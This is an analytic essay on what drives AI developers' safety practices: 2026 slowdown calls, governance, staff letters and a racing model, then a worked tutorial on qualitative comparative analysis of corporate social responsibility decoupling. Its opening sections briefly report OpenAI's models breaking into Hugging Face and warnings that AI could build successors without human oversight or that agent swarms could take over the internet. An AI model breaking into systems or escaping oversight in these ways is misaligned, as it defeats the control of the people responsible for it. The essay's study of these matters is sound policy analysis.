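If developers race only because stopping alone would put them behind, they should welcome a slowdown that binds everyone. During 2026, their leaders increasingly said they would. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on June 4 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. At the time, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. In late July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow development, which he called "in everyone's interest".

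On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking for a global slowdown. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities," he wrote (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). He also warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Four companies that rarely agree on anything had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

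These calls fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would do better if they all held back. But a chief executive gives up almost nothing by endorsing a joint slowdown while nobody can arrange one. The Future of Life Institute found that the companies' proposals in the first half of the year would take effect only if developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together under terms that each could verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

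A slowdown can also benefit the company in the lead. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. In late November Amodei followed up with proposals for legislation, including limits on how fast developers may use new models to build the next ones. Terry (2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. The proposals may still be right, but because they could serve Anthropic's interests, they are weaker evidence of conviction than a sacrifice would be.

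### How small departures become normal

In the racing model, teams cut safety deliberately. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that competitive pressure can also erode safety without anyone choosing to take a dangerous risk. The term "normalization of deviance" comes from research on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. As the launch schedule slipped, people who wanted to delay a flight increasingly had to prove that it was unsafe, whereas before, others had to prove that it was safe. The night before the launch, engineers warned that freezing weather could make the seals fail, but managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died.

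The mechanisms the paper finds in AI development include pressure to deliver and false comfort from past success. It also describes companies where safety teams' warnings don't reach the people who decide on a release, and outside oversight that depends too much on the company it is supposed to check. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. AI developers likewise write, run and enforce most of their own safety tests. A company could become steadily less safe even while completing every step in its safety framework.

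Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and all of them are disasters. They acknowledge that such cases show how the process works, not how often it leads to failure. Events at AI developers only partly support their account. Anthropic's escape clause did grow in stages. It covered emergencies in 2023, became a general exception in 2024, and was the starting point of the company's policy in 2026. But Anthropic published and defended each version, so it knew what it was giving up. And when it couldn't tell whether its models had become dangerous enough to need stricter biological safeguards, it introduced them anyway, which is the reverse of what NASA's managers did.

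OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the models involved might have reached the "critical" level of danger at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development. A week after disclosing the incident, OpenAI had not confirmed whether they had. A company that interprets its own thresholds can relax them without changing their wording. But Altman also said that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, which suggests that the company had not come to see such anomalies as normal.

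### Founders, governance and staff

The main reply to the competition argument is that developers with similar rivals behave differently. For example, Anthropic and xAI sell similar models in the same country but finished far apart in the AI Safety Index. Their founders, staff and self-imposed rules may explain the gap.

Amodei co-founded Anthropic to build AI carefully, and the company's procedures reflect some of that purpose. A designated officer must approve relevant decisions to develop or release a model. The board must approve changes to the safety framework after consulting the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees can report violations anonymously, and at least one person who receives the reports does not answer to the designated officer. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure linking a breached danger threshold to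 a release decision.

Other developers fall between them. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can overrule it. The institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement. Governance may matter most when a release would make money and someone inside the company objects.

Supporters of the competition argument can answer that Anthropic and xAI also hold different positions in the race, and that a leader can put more into safety than a company trying to catch up. But Anthropic published the industry's first safety framework in 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead of it in the market. A company guided by its market position would have been less likely to publish one first.

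*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how one company's convictions could also change its rivals, in a "Race to the Top". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks recruits who choose the company because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. But the British government was asking for safety policies in the same months, and Amodei has an obvious interest in the idea that a safety-minded company improves the industry by competing in it.

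The employee letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, is a rough measure of conviction among staff. More than 1,200 people at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but they did not ask for a slowdown now. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Of the 1,134 signatures on the first day, 533 came from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*.

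Anthropic is also the smallest of the first three. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a tally from that evening that used LinkedIn to estimate each company's staff. By that estimate, 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. The blogger found xAI conspicuously missing, but Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) lists it among the signatories' employers.

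The three companies rank in the same order on these shares as in the AI Safety Index. We would expect this if staff conviction mattered, but three companies are a very small sample, and employees sign more readily when their chief executive already has. Safety-minded people may also choose to work at Anthropic because of its practices, so the practices could produce the conviction as well as result from it.

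The text of the letter supports the case that competition decides. It says that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The people with the strongest convictions about safety asked for government help because they didn't think conviction would be enough.

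A study that used conviction as a condition would need to measure it separately from the conduct it is supposed to explain. If researchers called Anthropic committed because it behaves carefully, they could not use its commitment to explain that behaviour. Public statements are also a poor measure. Musk, for example, endorsed a slowdown in September, two months after xAI received a failing grade in the index. Researchers would do better to look at who has the power to stop a release and whether that person depends on the chief executive, because they can establish both without looking at what the company went on to do.

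### When rivals do not follow

Both sides accept that competition creates pressure, but they disagree about whether a company that cares about safety still acts differently when its rivals do not follow. Anthropic argued in February that the world could become less safe if one developer paused alone.

The racing model suggests that a committed company can reduce the risk of disaster a lot when it has one rival, but very little when it has many. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a team that insists on complete safety whatever the others do, but we can add one to the earlier example. With two teams, the careful team's chance of winning falls from one in two to about one in three. Its rival, now under less pressure, does best by raising its own safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the risk of disaster drops from 50% to about 12%. With five teams, the other four keep racing one another,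 and the risk drops only from 80% to about 75%.

Developers' behaviour gives some support to both sides. Anthropic introduced its biological safeguards on its own and says the cost was reasonable. It also gave up a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model. But it then dropped its promise to pause, and pausing could have cost it far more than either of those decisions.

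Anthropic's latest steps are a stronger test. In late November it said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. Acting alone, Anthropic accepted less than a quarter of the wait it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. As a rough measure, conviction added 14 days, and the shortfall from 60 to 90 days shows how much competition limits a company with strong convictions.

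Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's price is weak evidence of what a delay will cost. The company was also ahead of its rivals when it made the decision, so this could be the caution that the racing model allows a leader. The delay runs from November to January. If a rival releases a clearly better model in that time, conviction will be the better explanation if Anthropic still waits, and competition will be the better explanation if it cuts the delay short.

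## The case that combinations decide, and how the method finds them

Law, competition and conviction each explain the behaviour of some developers but not others. A single cause that nobody has tested yet may be decisive, or the causes may work only in combination. Conviction, for instance, may lead to safety practices only in a company that can tolerate the delay they cause. The American sociologist Charles Ragin introduced qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) in 1987 to study such combinations. His first cases were mostly countries and governments, which were too few for statistics but too many to compare closely.

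*Embracing Causal Complexity* (Misangyi, Greckhamer and colleagues, 2017) describes the view of causes that management researchers have built around the method. Supporters of this view expect outcomes to come from several conditions acting together ("conjunction"), and different combinations to lead to the same outcome ("equifinality"). They also think causes are asymmetric, meaning that a condition that helps in one combination may do harm in another, and that the reasons some companies act may have little to do with the reasons others don't. To take an invented example, one developer might publish a safety framework because its founders fear a catastrophe, while another, whose founders are just as afraid, publishes nothing because it has no staff to write one.

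Ragin calls a combination of causes a recipe. Flour, eggs and heat make a cake together, so it would be odd to ask what share of the cake comes from the heat.

### Recipes and separate effects

Social scientists use regression, their standard statistical technique, to answer a question much like that one. It estimates how much an outcome changes on average when one variable changes and the others stay fixed. In *The Limitations of Net-Effects Thinking*, Ragin accepts that such methods are rigorous but objects that they suit only a particular kind of question.

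Many theories instead claim that one set of cases is a subset of another. Ragin's *Set Relations in Social Research* (2006) gives the example of the "democratic peace", the idea that democracies don't go to war with each other. This means that pairs of democracies are a subset of the pairs of countries at peace. Most other pairs are at peace too, for many different reasons, so the correlation between democracy and peace is weak. A war between two democracies would be evidence against the theory, but the weak correlation is not.

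Regression can represent combinations through interaction terms, which let the effect of one variable depend on another. Misangyi and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that interactions among more than two variables are hard to interpret. QCA is poorly suited to isolating the effect of a single cause, and Rubinson and Ragin (2025), in their introduction to the method, *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research*, tell readers who want that to use something else.

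### Seventeen companies with similar policies

A study of large companies from before the AI boom shows how QCA works on a subject close to safety frameworks. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) examines why some firms carry out their social responsibility policies while others adopt them on paper without carrying them out consistently, a pattern sociologists call decoupling.

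They chose 17 multinationals in seven industries and gave them invented names. Within each industry they matched companies of similar size and geographic reach, including at least one that carried out its policies well and at least one that did not. The companies had similar formal commitments. All 17 had a code of ethics, a mission statement that mentioned social benefit, and reports that at least partly followed an international standard. Sixteen had joined the UN Global Compact, whose members promise responsible conduct, though it does not certify that they keep that promise. The exception, a technology company called SMART, was one of the best at carrying out its policies.

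Between late 2005 and early 2007 the team held 359 interviews, 169 with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaigners, regulators, unions and customer associations. They drew on earlier theories to pick four conditions that might explain the difference. The two industry conditions were whether a company could easily conceal a failure to carry out its policy and whether outsiders agreed on what companies in that industry owe society. The two company conditions were whether managers saw the policy as a business opportunity and whether they agreed with one another about the company's responsibilities.

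### Turning evidence into scores

The next step is calibration, which turns raw evidence into a score from 0 to 1 for how far a case belongs to a set. A score of 1 means the case is fully in the set, 0 means it is fully out, and 0.5, the crossover point, means it is as much in as out. The score for the absence of a condition is 1 minus the score for its presence.

Researchers need a standard from outside the data, such as an income level above which anyone would call a country developed, because a ranking would not be enough. Ragin points out in *Fuzzy Sets* that an uncalibrated thermometer could show which of two objects is warmer, but not whether either is hot.

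For numerical data, Ragin's "direct method" starts with three values that the researcher has to justify: a threshold *f* for full membership, a crossover point *c*, and a threshold *n* for full non-membership. It then converts a raw value *x* in two steps:

*z* = 3 × (*x* − *c*) / (*f* − *c*) if *x* is at or above the crossover, or 3 × (*x* − *c*) / (*c* − *n*) if it is below

membership = e^*z* / (1 + e^*z*)

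The 3 gives a case at the upper threshold a score of about 0.95 and a case at the lower threshold a score of about 0.05. Beyond those thresholds the curve flattens, so further differences barely change the score.

Ragin applies this to national income per person. For the set of developed countries, the upper threshold is $20,000, the crossover is $5,000 and the lower threshold is $2,500. Turkey's income in those data is $2,980, which is $2,020 below the crossover, so *z* is 3 × (−2,020) / 2,500, or about −2.42, and Turkey's membership is 0.08. For the set of "at least moderately developed" countries, Ragin lowers the crossover to $2,500 and the upper threshold to $7,500, and Turkey's membership rises to 0.57. Turkey's income is the same in both calculations, so its change from almost fully out to slightly in comes only from how the set is defined.

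Crilly and colleagues worked mainly from interviews and used coarser scoring steps. To measure how easily companies could conceal poor conduct, they asked outsiders to rate companies' social performance from 1 to 10. They then compared 302 of those ratings with scores from Innovest, a ratings agency with better information. Outsiders consistently rated banking and food companies too generously, so those industries scored 1 for ease of concealment. Chemical companies scored 0 because data on their emissions are public.

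To measure agreement, two researchers independently coded each interviewee's view of corporate responsibility from 1 (obey the law and serve shareholders) to 3 (help solve society's problems). The more the views varied within an industry or a management team, the lower its score for agreement. To find out whether managers saw an opportunity, the research team had executives divide ten points among four reasons for social engagement, two about cutting risks and costs and two about sales and new opportunities.

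The outcome, implementation, depended on whether social responsibility affected a company's targets, staff appraisals, strategy and daily operations.

| Company | Industry | Concealment easy | Outsiders agree | Opportunity | Managers agree | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | High-tech | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TECHNIC | High-tech | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SILICON | High-tech | 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
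| NUCLEUS | Chemicals | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| FUSION | Chemicals | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 |
| SCIENTIFIC | Chemicals | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| EXCAVATION | Extractive | 0.66 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| RESOURCE | Extractive | 0.66 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| MINER | Extractive | 0.66 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| POWER | Energy | 0.66 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ENERGETIC | Energy | 0.66 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.5 |
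| HIGHFINANCE | Banking | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| CAPITAL | Banking | 1 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| EDIBLE | Food | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CONSUMPTION | Food | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DRUG | Pharmaceutical | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| MEDICAL | Pharmaceutical | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Several of the cut-offs were set at gaps between the values in the sample. For example, a management team counted as in full agreement if the variance of its answers was below 0.3, and as fully divided if it was above 0.6. Misangyi and colleagues treat such cut-offs as a fallback for when neither theory nor outside evidence provides a standard.

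The column on concealment shows that an overall average can hide opposite patterns. The average implementation score is 0.56 both for the nine companies that could conceal poor conduct fairly easily and for the eight that could not. But easy concealment went with better conduct in companies whose managers saw an opportunity (an average of 0.83, against 0.63 where concealment was hard) and with worse conduct in the rest (0.42 against 0.50).

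These groups are tiny (the one that averages 0.83 has three companies), but this is the kind of pattern that supporters of QCA expect. A regression with an interaction term could also detect it. But a regression that allowed for every combination of the four conditions would need 16 coefficients, and there are only 17 companies.

### Testing for necessary conditions

Before looking at combinations, researchers check whether the outcome ever occurs without a given condition. If a condition is necessary, no case should belong more to the outcome than to the condition. Let *x* be a case's score for the condition and *y* its score for the outcome. Ragin's measure of how well the cases fit is:

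consistency of necessity = sum of min(*x*, *y*) / sum of *y*

Here min(*x*, *y*) is the smaller of the two scores. Rubinson and Ragin call a condition "almost always necessary" only if the result is above 0.9.

None of the four conditions comes close to being necessary. In the table, seeing an opportunity scores 0.70, agreement among managers scores 0.68, and the other two score lower. Nor is the absence of any condition necessary. In the same test for *failure* to carry out the policy, the highest score is 0.74, for the absence of an opportunity.

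A condition can pass the test and still be useless. Ragin notes that almost every heroin addict in the United States once drank milk, but so did nearly everyone else. So researchers also check how many of the cases with the condition have the outcome.

A condition can also fail the necessity test and still matter a great deal. Rubinson and Ragin demonstrate the method on 39 Mexican women whom the United States had sent back across the border, and ask which of them intended to cross again. Strong ties to the United States, such as family or years of residence, scored 0.85 on the test, just short of the threshold, yet they were part of all four recipes the analysis found. Together the recipes accounted for only 55% of the outcome, so some women may have planned to return for other reasons.

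### The truth table

A truth table has one row for each possible configuration. Four conditions, each present or absent, make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rows. Each case goes in the row that matches which of its scores are above 0.5 and which are below.

The software drops any case with a score of exactly 0.5, because that score counts as neither present nor absent. Crilly and colleagues kept these cases by entering 0.5 as 0.499, which counts as absent. That change determined which row nine of the 17 companies fell into.

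The companies fall into ten rows. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, show how consistently each configuration goes with implementation and with decoupling.

| Concealment easy | Outsiders agree | Opportunity | Managers agree | Companies | Implementation | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes | SMART | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| No | No | No | Yes | NUCLEUS, FUSION, MEDICAL | 1.00 | 0.67 |
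| Yes | No | No | Yes | HIGHFINANCE | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | EDIBLE, CAPITAL | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | POWER | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| No | No | Yes | No | TECHNIC, SILICON, DRUG | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | EXCAVATION, RESOURCE | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | MINER, ENERGETIC | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Yes | No | No | No | CONSUMPTION | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| No | No | No | No | SCIENTIFIC | 0.00 | 1.00 |

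The other six rows are logical remainders, which are possible configurations with no real case. Four combine hard concealment with outsiders who agree. The other two combine easy concealment, an opportunity and managers who agree. Gaps like these are normal in social research, and QCA researchers call the problem limited diversity.

Researchers then choose a cut-off score and keep only the rows above it. Rubinson and Ragin advise at least 0.80 for organisations and countries, but accept 0.75 for individual people, who vary more. Crilly and colleagues used 0.748. The choice hardly matters for implementation, because five rows score 1.00 and no other row scores more than about 0.50, but it matters more for decoupling.

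### Simplifying the rows

Each row above the cut-off is an explanation, but probably a longer one than necessary. The software shortens these explanations through a step called minimisation, which looks for pairs of rows that differ in only one condition. A capital letter means a condition is present, and a small letter means it is absent. If cases with ABC and cases with ABc both show the outcome, C makes no difference when A and B are present, and the two rows reduce to AB.

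At both EDIBLE and POWER, concealment was easy, and managers saw the policy as an opportunity but did not agree with one another. Outsiders agreed on what they expected of energy companies like POWER but not of food companies like EDIBLE. Both companies implemented the policy, so the method drops outsiders' agreement and keeps the other three conditions as one route to implementation.

The rows for SMART and NUCLEUS differ only in whether managers saw the policy as an opportunity, so they reduce to "concealment hard, outsiders divided, managers in agreement". The rows for NUCLEUS and HIGHFINANCE differ only in how easy concealment was, so they reduce to "outsiders divided, policy not seen as an opportunity, managers in agreement", which leaves three routes in place of the original five rows.

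### Three versions of the answer

These three routes use only configurations that real companies had, and QCA researchers call such a result the *complex* solution. One route requires managers *not* to agree, though it's hard to see how disagreement would help a company carry out its policy.

The condition is there because the table has gaps. No company combined easy concealment, an opportunity and managers who agreed, so the software had nothing to pair with EDIBLE and POWER and could not drop the disagreement. A researcher can fill the gap by assuming what such a company would have done. The *parsimonious* solution allows any assumption about empty rows that makes the answer shorter. For these data it has just two routes: "concealment easy, policy seen as an opportunity" and "outsiders divided, managers in agreement".

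The *intermediate* solution allows only assumptions that theory or other evidence supports, which Misangyi and colleagues call "easy" counterfactuals. Crilly and colleagues published an intermediate solution that keeps disagreement as a condition and matches the complex solution exactly. Another researcher might have dropped the disagreement because it seemed obvious that a company which carried out its policy despite disagreement would also have done so with agreement. Keeping it was reasonable, because at RESOURCE the managers agreed and the company still did very little.

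Many management researchers report the parsimonious and intermediate solutions together, using terms from *Building Better Causal Theories* (Fiss, 2011). Conditions that appear in both solutions are "core", and those that appear only in the intermediate one are "peripheral". Managers' disagreement is a peripheral condition on the route that EDIBLE and POWER followed.

The shortest solution isn't always the best. In Rubinson and Ragin's study of migrants, the parsimonious solution had seven recipes, but three of them added nothing to the others. The intermediate solution had four recipes, and they made more sense.

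### Consistency and coverage

Researchers judge each finished route by two numbers. Consistency measures how reliably cases on the route show the outcome, and coverage measures how much of the outcome the route accounts for. With *x* now standing for a case's membership in the route, the formulas are:

consistency = sum of min(*x*, *y*) / sum of *x*

coverage = sum of min(*x*, *y*) / sum of *y*

Coverage has the same formula as the consistency of a necessary condition, so what the number means depends on the question.

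A case's membership in a route is its lowest score among the route's conditions, since a recipe is only as complete as its scarcest ingredient. Take the route "concealment easy, policy seen as an opportunity, managers not in agreement". POWER scores 0.66 for concealment, 1 for opportunity and 0.5 for disagreement, so its membership is 0.5. Five companies have some membership:

| Company | Membership in the route (*x*) | Implementation (*y*) | Smaller of the two |
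|---|---|---|---|
| EDIBLE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| POWER | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| CAPITAL | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ENERGETIC | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| DRUG | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Total | 2.66 | | 2.66 |

Consistency is 2.66 / 2.66 = 1.00. The implementation scores of all 17 companies add up to 9.5, so coverage is 2.66 / 9.5 = 0.28. Both figures match the published ones.

The consistency score of 1.00 rests on little evidence. Only EDIBLE is fully on this route. CAPITAL is half on it and only half carried out its policy, which counts as a perfect fit under the formula. Ragin warns that three successes out of three could easily be luck, and says that most social scientists would find 17 out of 20 more convincing even though it is less consistent.

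Raising coverage often lowers consistency, and vice versa. Dropping the managers' disagreement from the route, as the parsimonious solution does, raises coverage from 0.28 to 0.37 but lowers consistency from 1.00 to 0.88. The looser definition includes RESOURCE as a partial member, and RESOURCE did not carry out its policy.

### The routes to implementation and decoupling

The conditions that explain an outcome's absence may not be the opposite of those that explain its presence, so researchers analyse the absence separately. Crilly and colleagues found three routes to implementation and two to decoupling. They treat the two implementation routes that depend on agreement among managers as versions of one path, which they call "routine" implementation.

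| Route | Conditions | Consistency | Coverage | Typical companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic implementation | Concealment easy, opportunity, managers disagree | 1.00 | 0.28 | EDIBLE, POWER |
| Routine implementation, first version | Concealment hard, outsiders divided, managers agree | 1.00 | 0.32 | SMART, NUCLEUS |
| Routine implementation, second version | Outsiders divided, no opportunity, managers agree | 1.00 | 0.26 | HIGHFINANCE, NUCLEUS |
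| Evasive decoupling | Concealment easy, no opportunity, managers disagree | 0.94 | 0.31 | CONSUMPTION, ENERGETIC, MINER |
| Emergent decoupling | Concealment hard, outsiders divided, managers disagree | 0.80 | 0.27 | SILICON, TECHNIC, SCIENTIFIC |

Together, the routes to implementation cover 0.67 of the outcome, which is less than the sum of their separate figures because the routes overlap. The two decoupling routes cover 0.58.

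Strategic implementation and evasive decoupling differ only in whether managers saw an opportunity, which explains the puzzle about concealment. If outsiders can't see what a company does, a company with nothing to gain can publish a policy and ignore it. But because outsiders in such an industry trust nobody, a company that wants something from them, such as a supplier's know-how or a community's permission to operate, has to show them that its conduct is real. EDIBLE and CONSUMPTION are both food companies with the same scores on the other three conditions, but only EDIBLE's managers saw an opportunity, and only EDIBLE carried out its policy.

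Routine implementation depends less on outsiders. People at SMART said that social commitments had been part of the company's culture since its founding. A manager at NUCLEUS said that people near the top of the company decided what mattered and then applied it everywhere.

The paper takes its title from the two kinds of decoupling. CONSUMPTION, ENERGETIC and MINER were "faking it". All three ran social responsibility from their communications or corporate relations departments, and outsiders accused them of using it for show. SILICON, TECHNIC and SCIENTIFIC were "muddling through". They left much of the work to local managers, who disagreed about what the policy required. One environmental campaigner who had visited TECHNIC's factories in China thought that headquarters knew too little about conditions there. The evidence about motives comes from the interviews, since the truth table could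 not show whether a company meant to deceive anyone. Rubinson and Ragin likewise say that QCA in general describes which combinations go with an outcome, and that researchers have to return to the cases to find out why.

The finding about muddling through is also the most fragile. It depends on the row containing TECHNIC, SILICON and DRUG, which share a configuration but had different outcomes. SILICON did not carry out its policy, TECHNIC did so partly and DRUG did so fully. Before rounding, the row's score for decoupling is 0.748, exactly the cut-off that Crilly and colleagues chose. With a cut-off of 0.80, the row would drop out and the emergent route would become "outsiders divided, no opportunity, managers disagree", which SILICON and TECHNIC would no longer fit. However, the advice to use 0.80 dates from 2025, and Ragin's 2006 warning concerned scores below 0.75. The interviews still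 suggest that both companies muddled through, but the set analysis supports this only with a lenient cut-off.

The results fit the general theory's claims of conjunction and equifinality well, because no single condition was enough and companies reached the same outcome in different ways. Managers' disagreement appears on routes to both outcomes, so its role depends on which conditions accompany it. The results give less support to the claim that success and failure need separate explanations. Nine of the ten occupied rows were assigned to either success or failure, so the second analysis mostly confirmed what remained from the first.

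A cause can also be missed when its effect takes time to appear. CAPITAL fits the strategic route but had only a mediocre record. It adopted its policy in 2004, well after the others, and later ratings suggest that it improved. A truth table records one moment, and Crilly and colleagues say that showing their patterns are causal would require experiments or data collected over time.

### When identical cases differ

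The row that ended up on neither side contains EXCAVATION and RESOURCE. Both are extractive companies from Britain or North America, and they have the same scores on all four conditions (0.66, 1, 0.33 and 1). EXCAVATION applied the same social and environmental standards across the whole company and scored 1 for implementation. RESOURCE scored 0, because it had targets that outsiders considered lax and judged few of its employees by them.

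Rubinson and Ragin call this a contradiction and treat it as a reason to re-examine the cases. The outcome may be partly random, the researcher may have scored a company wrongly, or the analysis may be missing a condition. The four conditions as scored cannot explain the difference, whatever the cut-off. Neither company is on any of the five routes, and EXCAVATION alone makes up about a third of the implementation that the published routes do not cover.

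The interviews suggest an answer. RESOURCE's managers agreed on a narrow view of what the company owed society, and they gave the policy little money. Crilly and colleagues tentatively suggest that attacks by activists had united the managers against a common enemy. The agreement score measured only how similar the managers' answers were, not their content. A revised condition, such as "managers agree on broad responsibilities", might distinguish the two companies.

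The danger is that a researcher who keeps looking will always find a condition that removes the contradiction, because any two companies differ in something. Adding it as a fifth condition doubles the table to 32 rows, most of them empty because there are only 17 companies.

A better test is whether the new condition also explains cases that were not used to propose it. NUCLEUS and FUSION, two chemical companies, also have the same four scores, yet NUCLEUS carried out its policy fully and FUSION only in part. If FUSION's managers also turned out to agree on a narrower view than NUCLEUS's managers did, the explanation for RESOURCE would be much more believable.

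## What earlier studies of firms and governments found

Researchers have used QCA to study shoe brands, factories, charities and governments. Many of these faced choices like those of AI developers, such as whether to accept a standard that no law required, and how seriously to take it. If combinations of conditions decide such choices, each combination should predict outcomes clearly better than any single condition in it. Four of the studies published enough data to check this, and the results are mixed.

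### Joining under pressure

Marx (2008), in *Limits to non‐state market regulation*, studied what led some of 17 international sport footwear companies to join the Fair Labor Association, a body in which companies and outside groups together set and check standards for factories. Joining it is much like signing a safety pledge. Marx concluded that a company joined only if it had faced sustained pressure from campaign groups and its shares traded on a stock exchange.

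Marx's result is weaker evidence for combinations than it sounds. If every company that joined was both under pressure and listed, the result amounts to two separate necessary conditions. It also does not mean that pressure on a listed company is enough to make it join.

The requirement that a firm be publicly traded does not carry over to AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Mistral were all private when they signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private when they published their first safety frameworks. Being publicly traded may have mattered in the shoe industry because shareholders can sell quickly after bad publicity. Private AI developers have to worry about other groups, including governments and their own staff. The requirement that a firm be under pressure fits AI developers better, since several published frameworks just before the Paris summit, but it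 does not hold for any developer that would have published anyway.

### Improvement at 19 European companies

Joining an association requires little of a company if nothing else changes. Halme, Rintamäki and colleagues (2020) looked instead at the results of corporate social responsibility (CSR) in *When Is There a Sustainability Case for CSR?* They studied 19 large European companies that presented themselves as responsible, in the car, construction, technology, retail and textile industries. They interviewed 101 people inside the companies and 66 outside, and compared figures such as carbon emissions, water use and workplace injuries over three years. They scored environmental and social improvement separately.

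They used five conditions:

- pressure from outsiders
- accountable owners, such as a founding family or the members of a cooperative, as opposed to scattered shareholders
- a strong CSR department
- a formal management system, ideally certified to an outside standard
- integration of responsibility into the core business, for example in how the company designs its products

The table lists the four routes to improvement. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows how many companies were more in each route than out of it, and how many of those improved.

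| Improvement | Conditions | Consistency | Coverage | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Pressure, formal system, no accountable owners | 0.84 | 0.61 | 4 of 6 |
| Environmental | Pressure, accountable owners, strong department, integration | 1.00 | 0.31 | 3 of 3 |
| Social | Formal system, integration | 0.77 | 0.74 | 6 of 7 |
| Social | Accountable owners, integration | 0.69 | 0.33 | 2 of 4 |

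Ownership affected how companies improved their environmental record more than whether they improved it. Listed companies relied on certified systems, partly because investors and customers follow outside ratings. The three companies with accountable owners (an employee cooperative, a customer cooperative and a firm owned by a family foundation) preferred their own arrangements. Nobody has tested this on AI developers, but if they resemble these companies, a listed company such as Google would rely on procedures that outsiders can check, while a founder-controlled company would depend more on its founders' beliefs.

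Pressure is part of both environmental routes, but it was not enough on its own. Eight of the fourteen companies that faced environmental pressure improved, compared with one of the five that faced none.

The social results are much less reliable. Three companies fit both a route to improvement (accountable owners and integration) and one of the four routes to failure (accountable owners and a strong department). Only one of the three improved, so these combinations of conditions don't explain either outcome.

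Ten of the 19 companies improved their environmental or social record, but not both. A carmaker that Halme and colleagues call AUTO applied a certified environmental system at all its sites and cut its environmental impact, but its social record did not improve. Its top managers had rejected a proposal to set targets for carbon, social business and diversity, and one employee called sustainable development "a varnish coating in the company". AI developers such as xAI are similarly uneven, so combining a developer's practices into one score would hide much of the variation that needs explaining.

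### Plans that charities used and plans they shelved

Strategic plans spread among American charities much as safety frameworks have spread among developers, with funders and boards asking for them. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofits around San Francisco. The director of a youth centre said of planning, "I think it's helpful because it's what other people want." Planning had become part of the routine at 49 of the nonprofits, while 24 had a plan that changed nothing.

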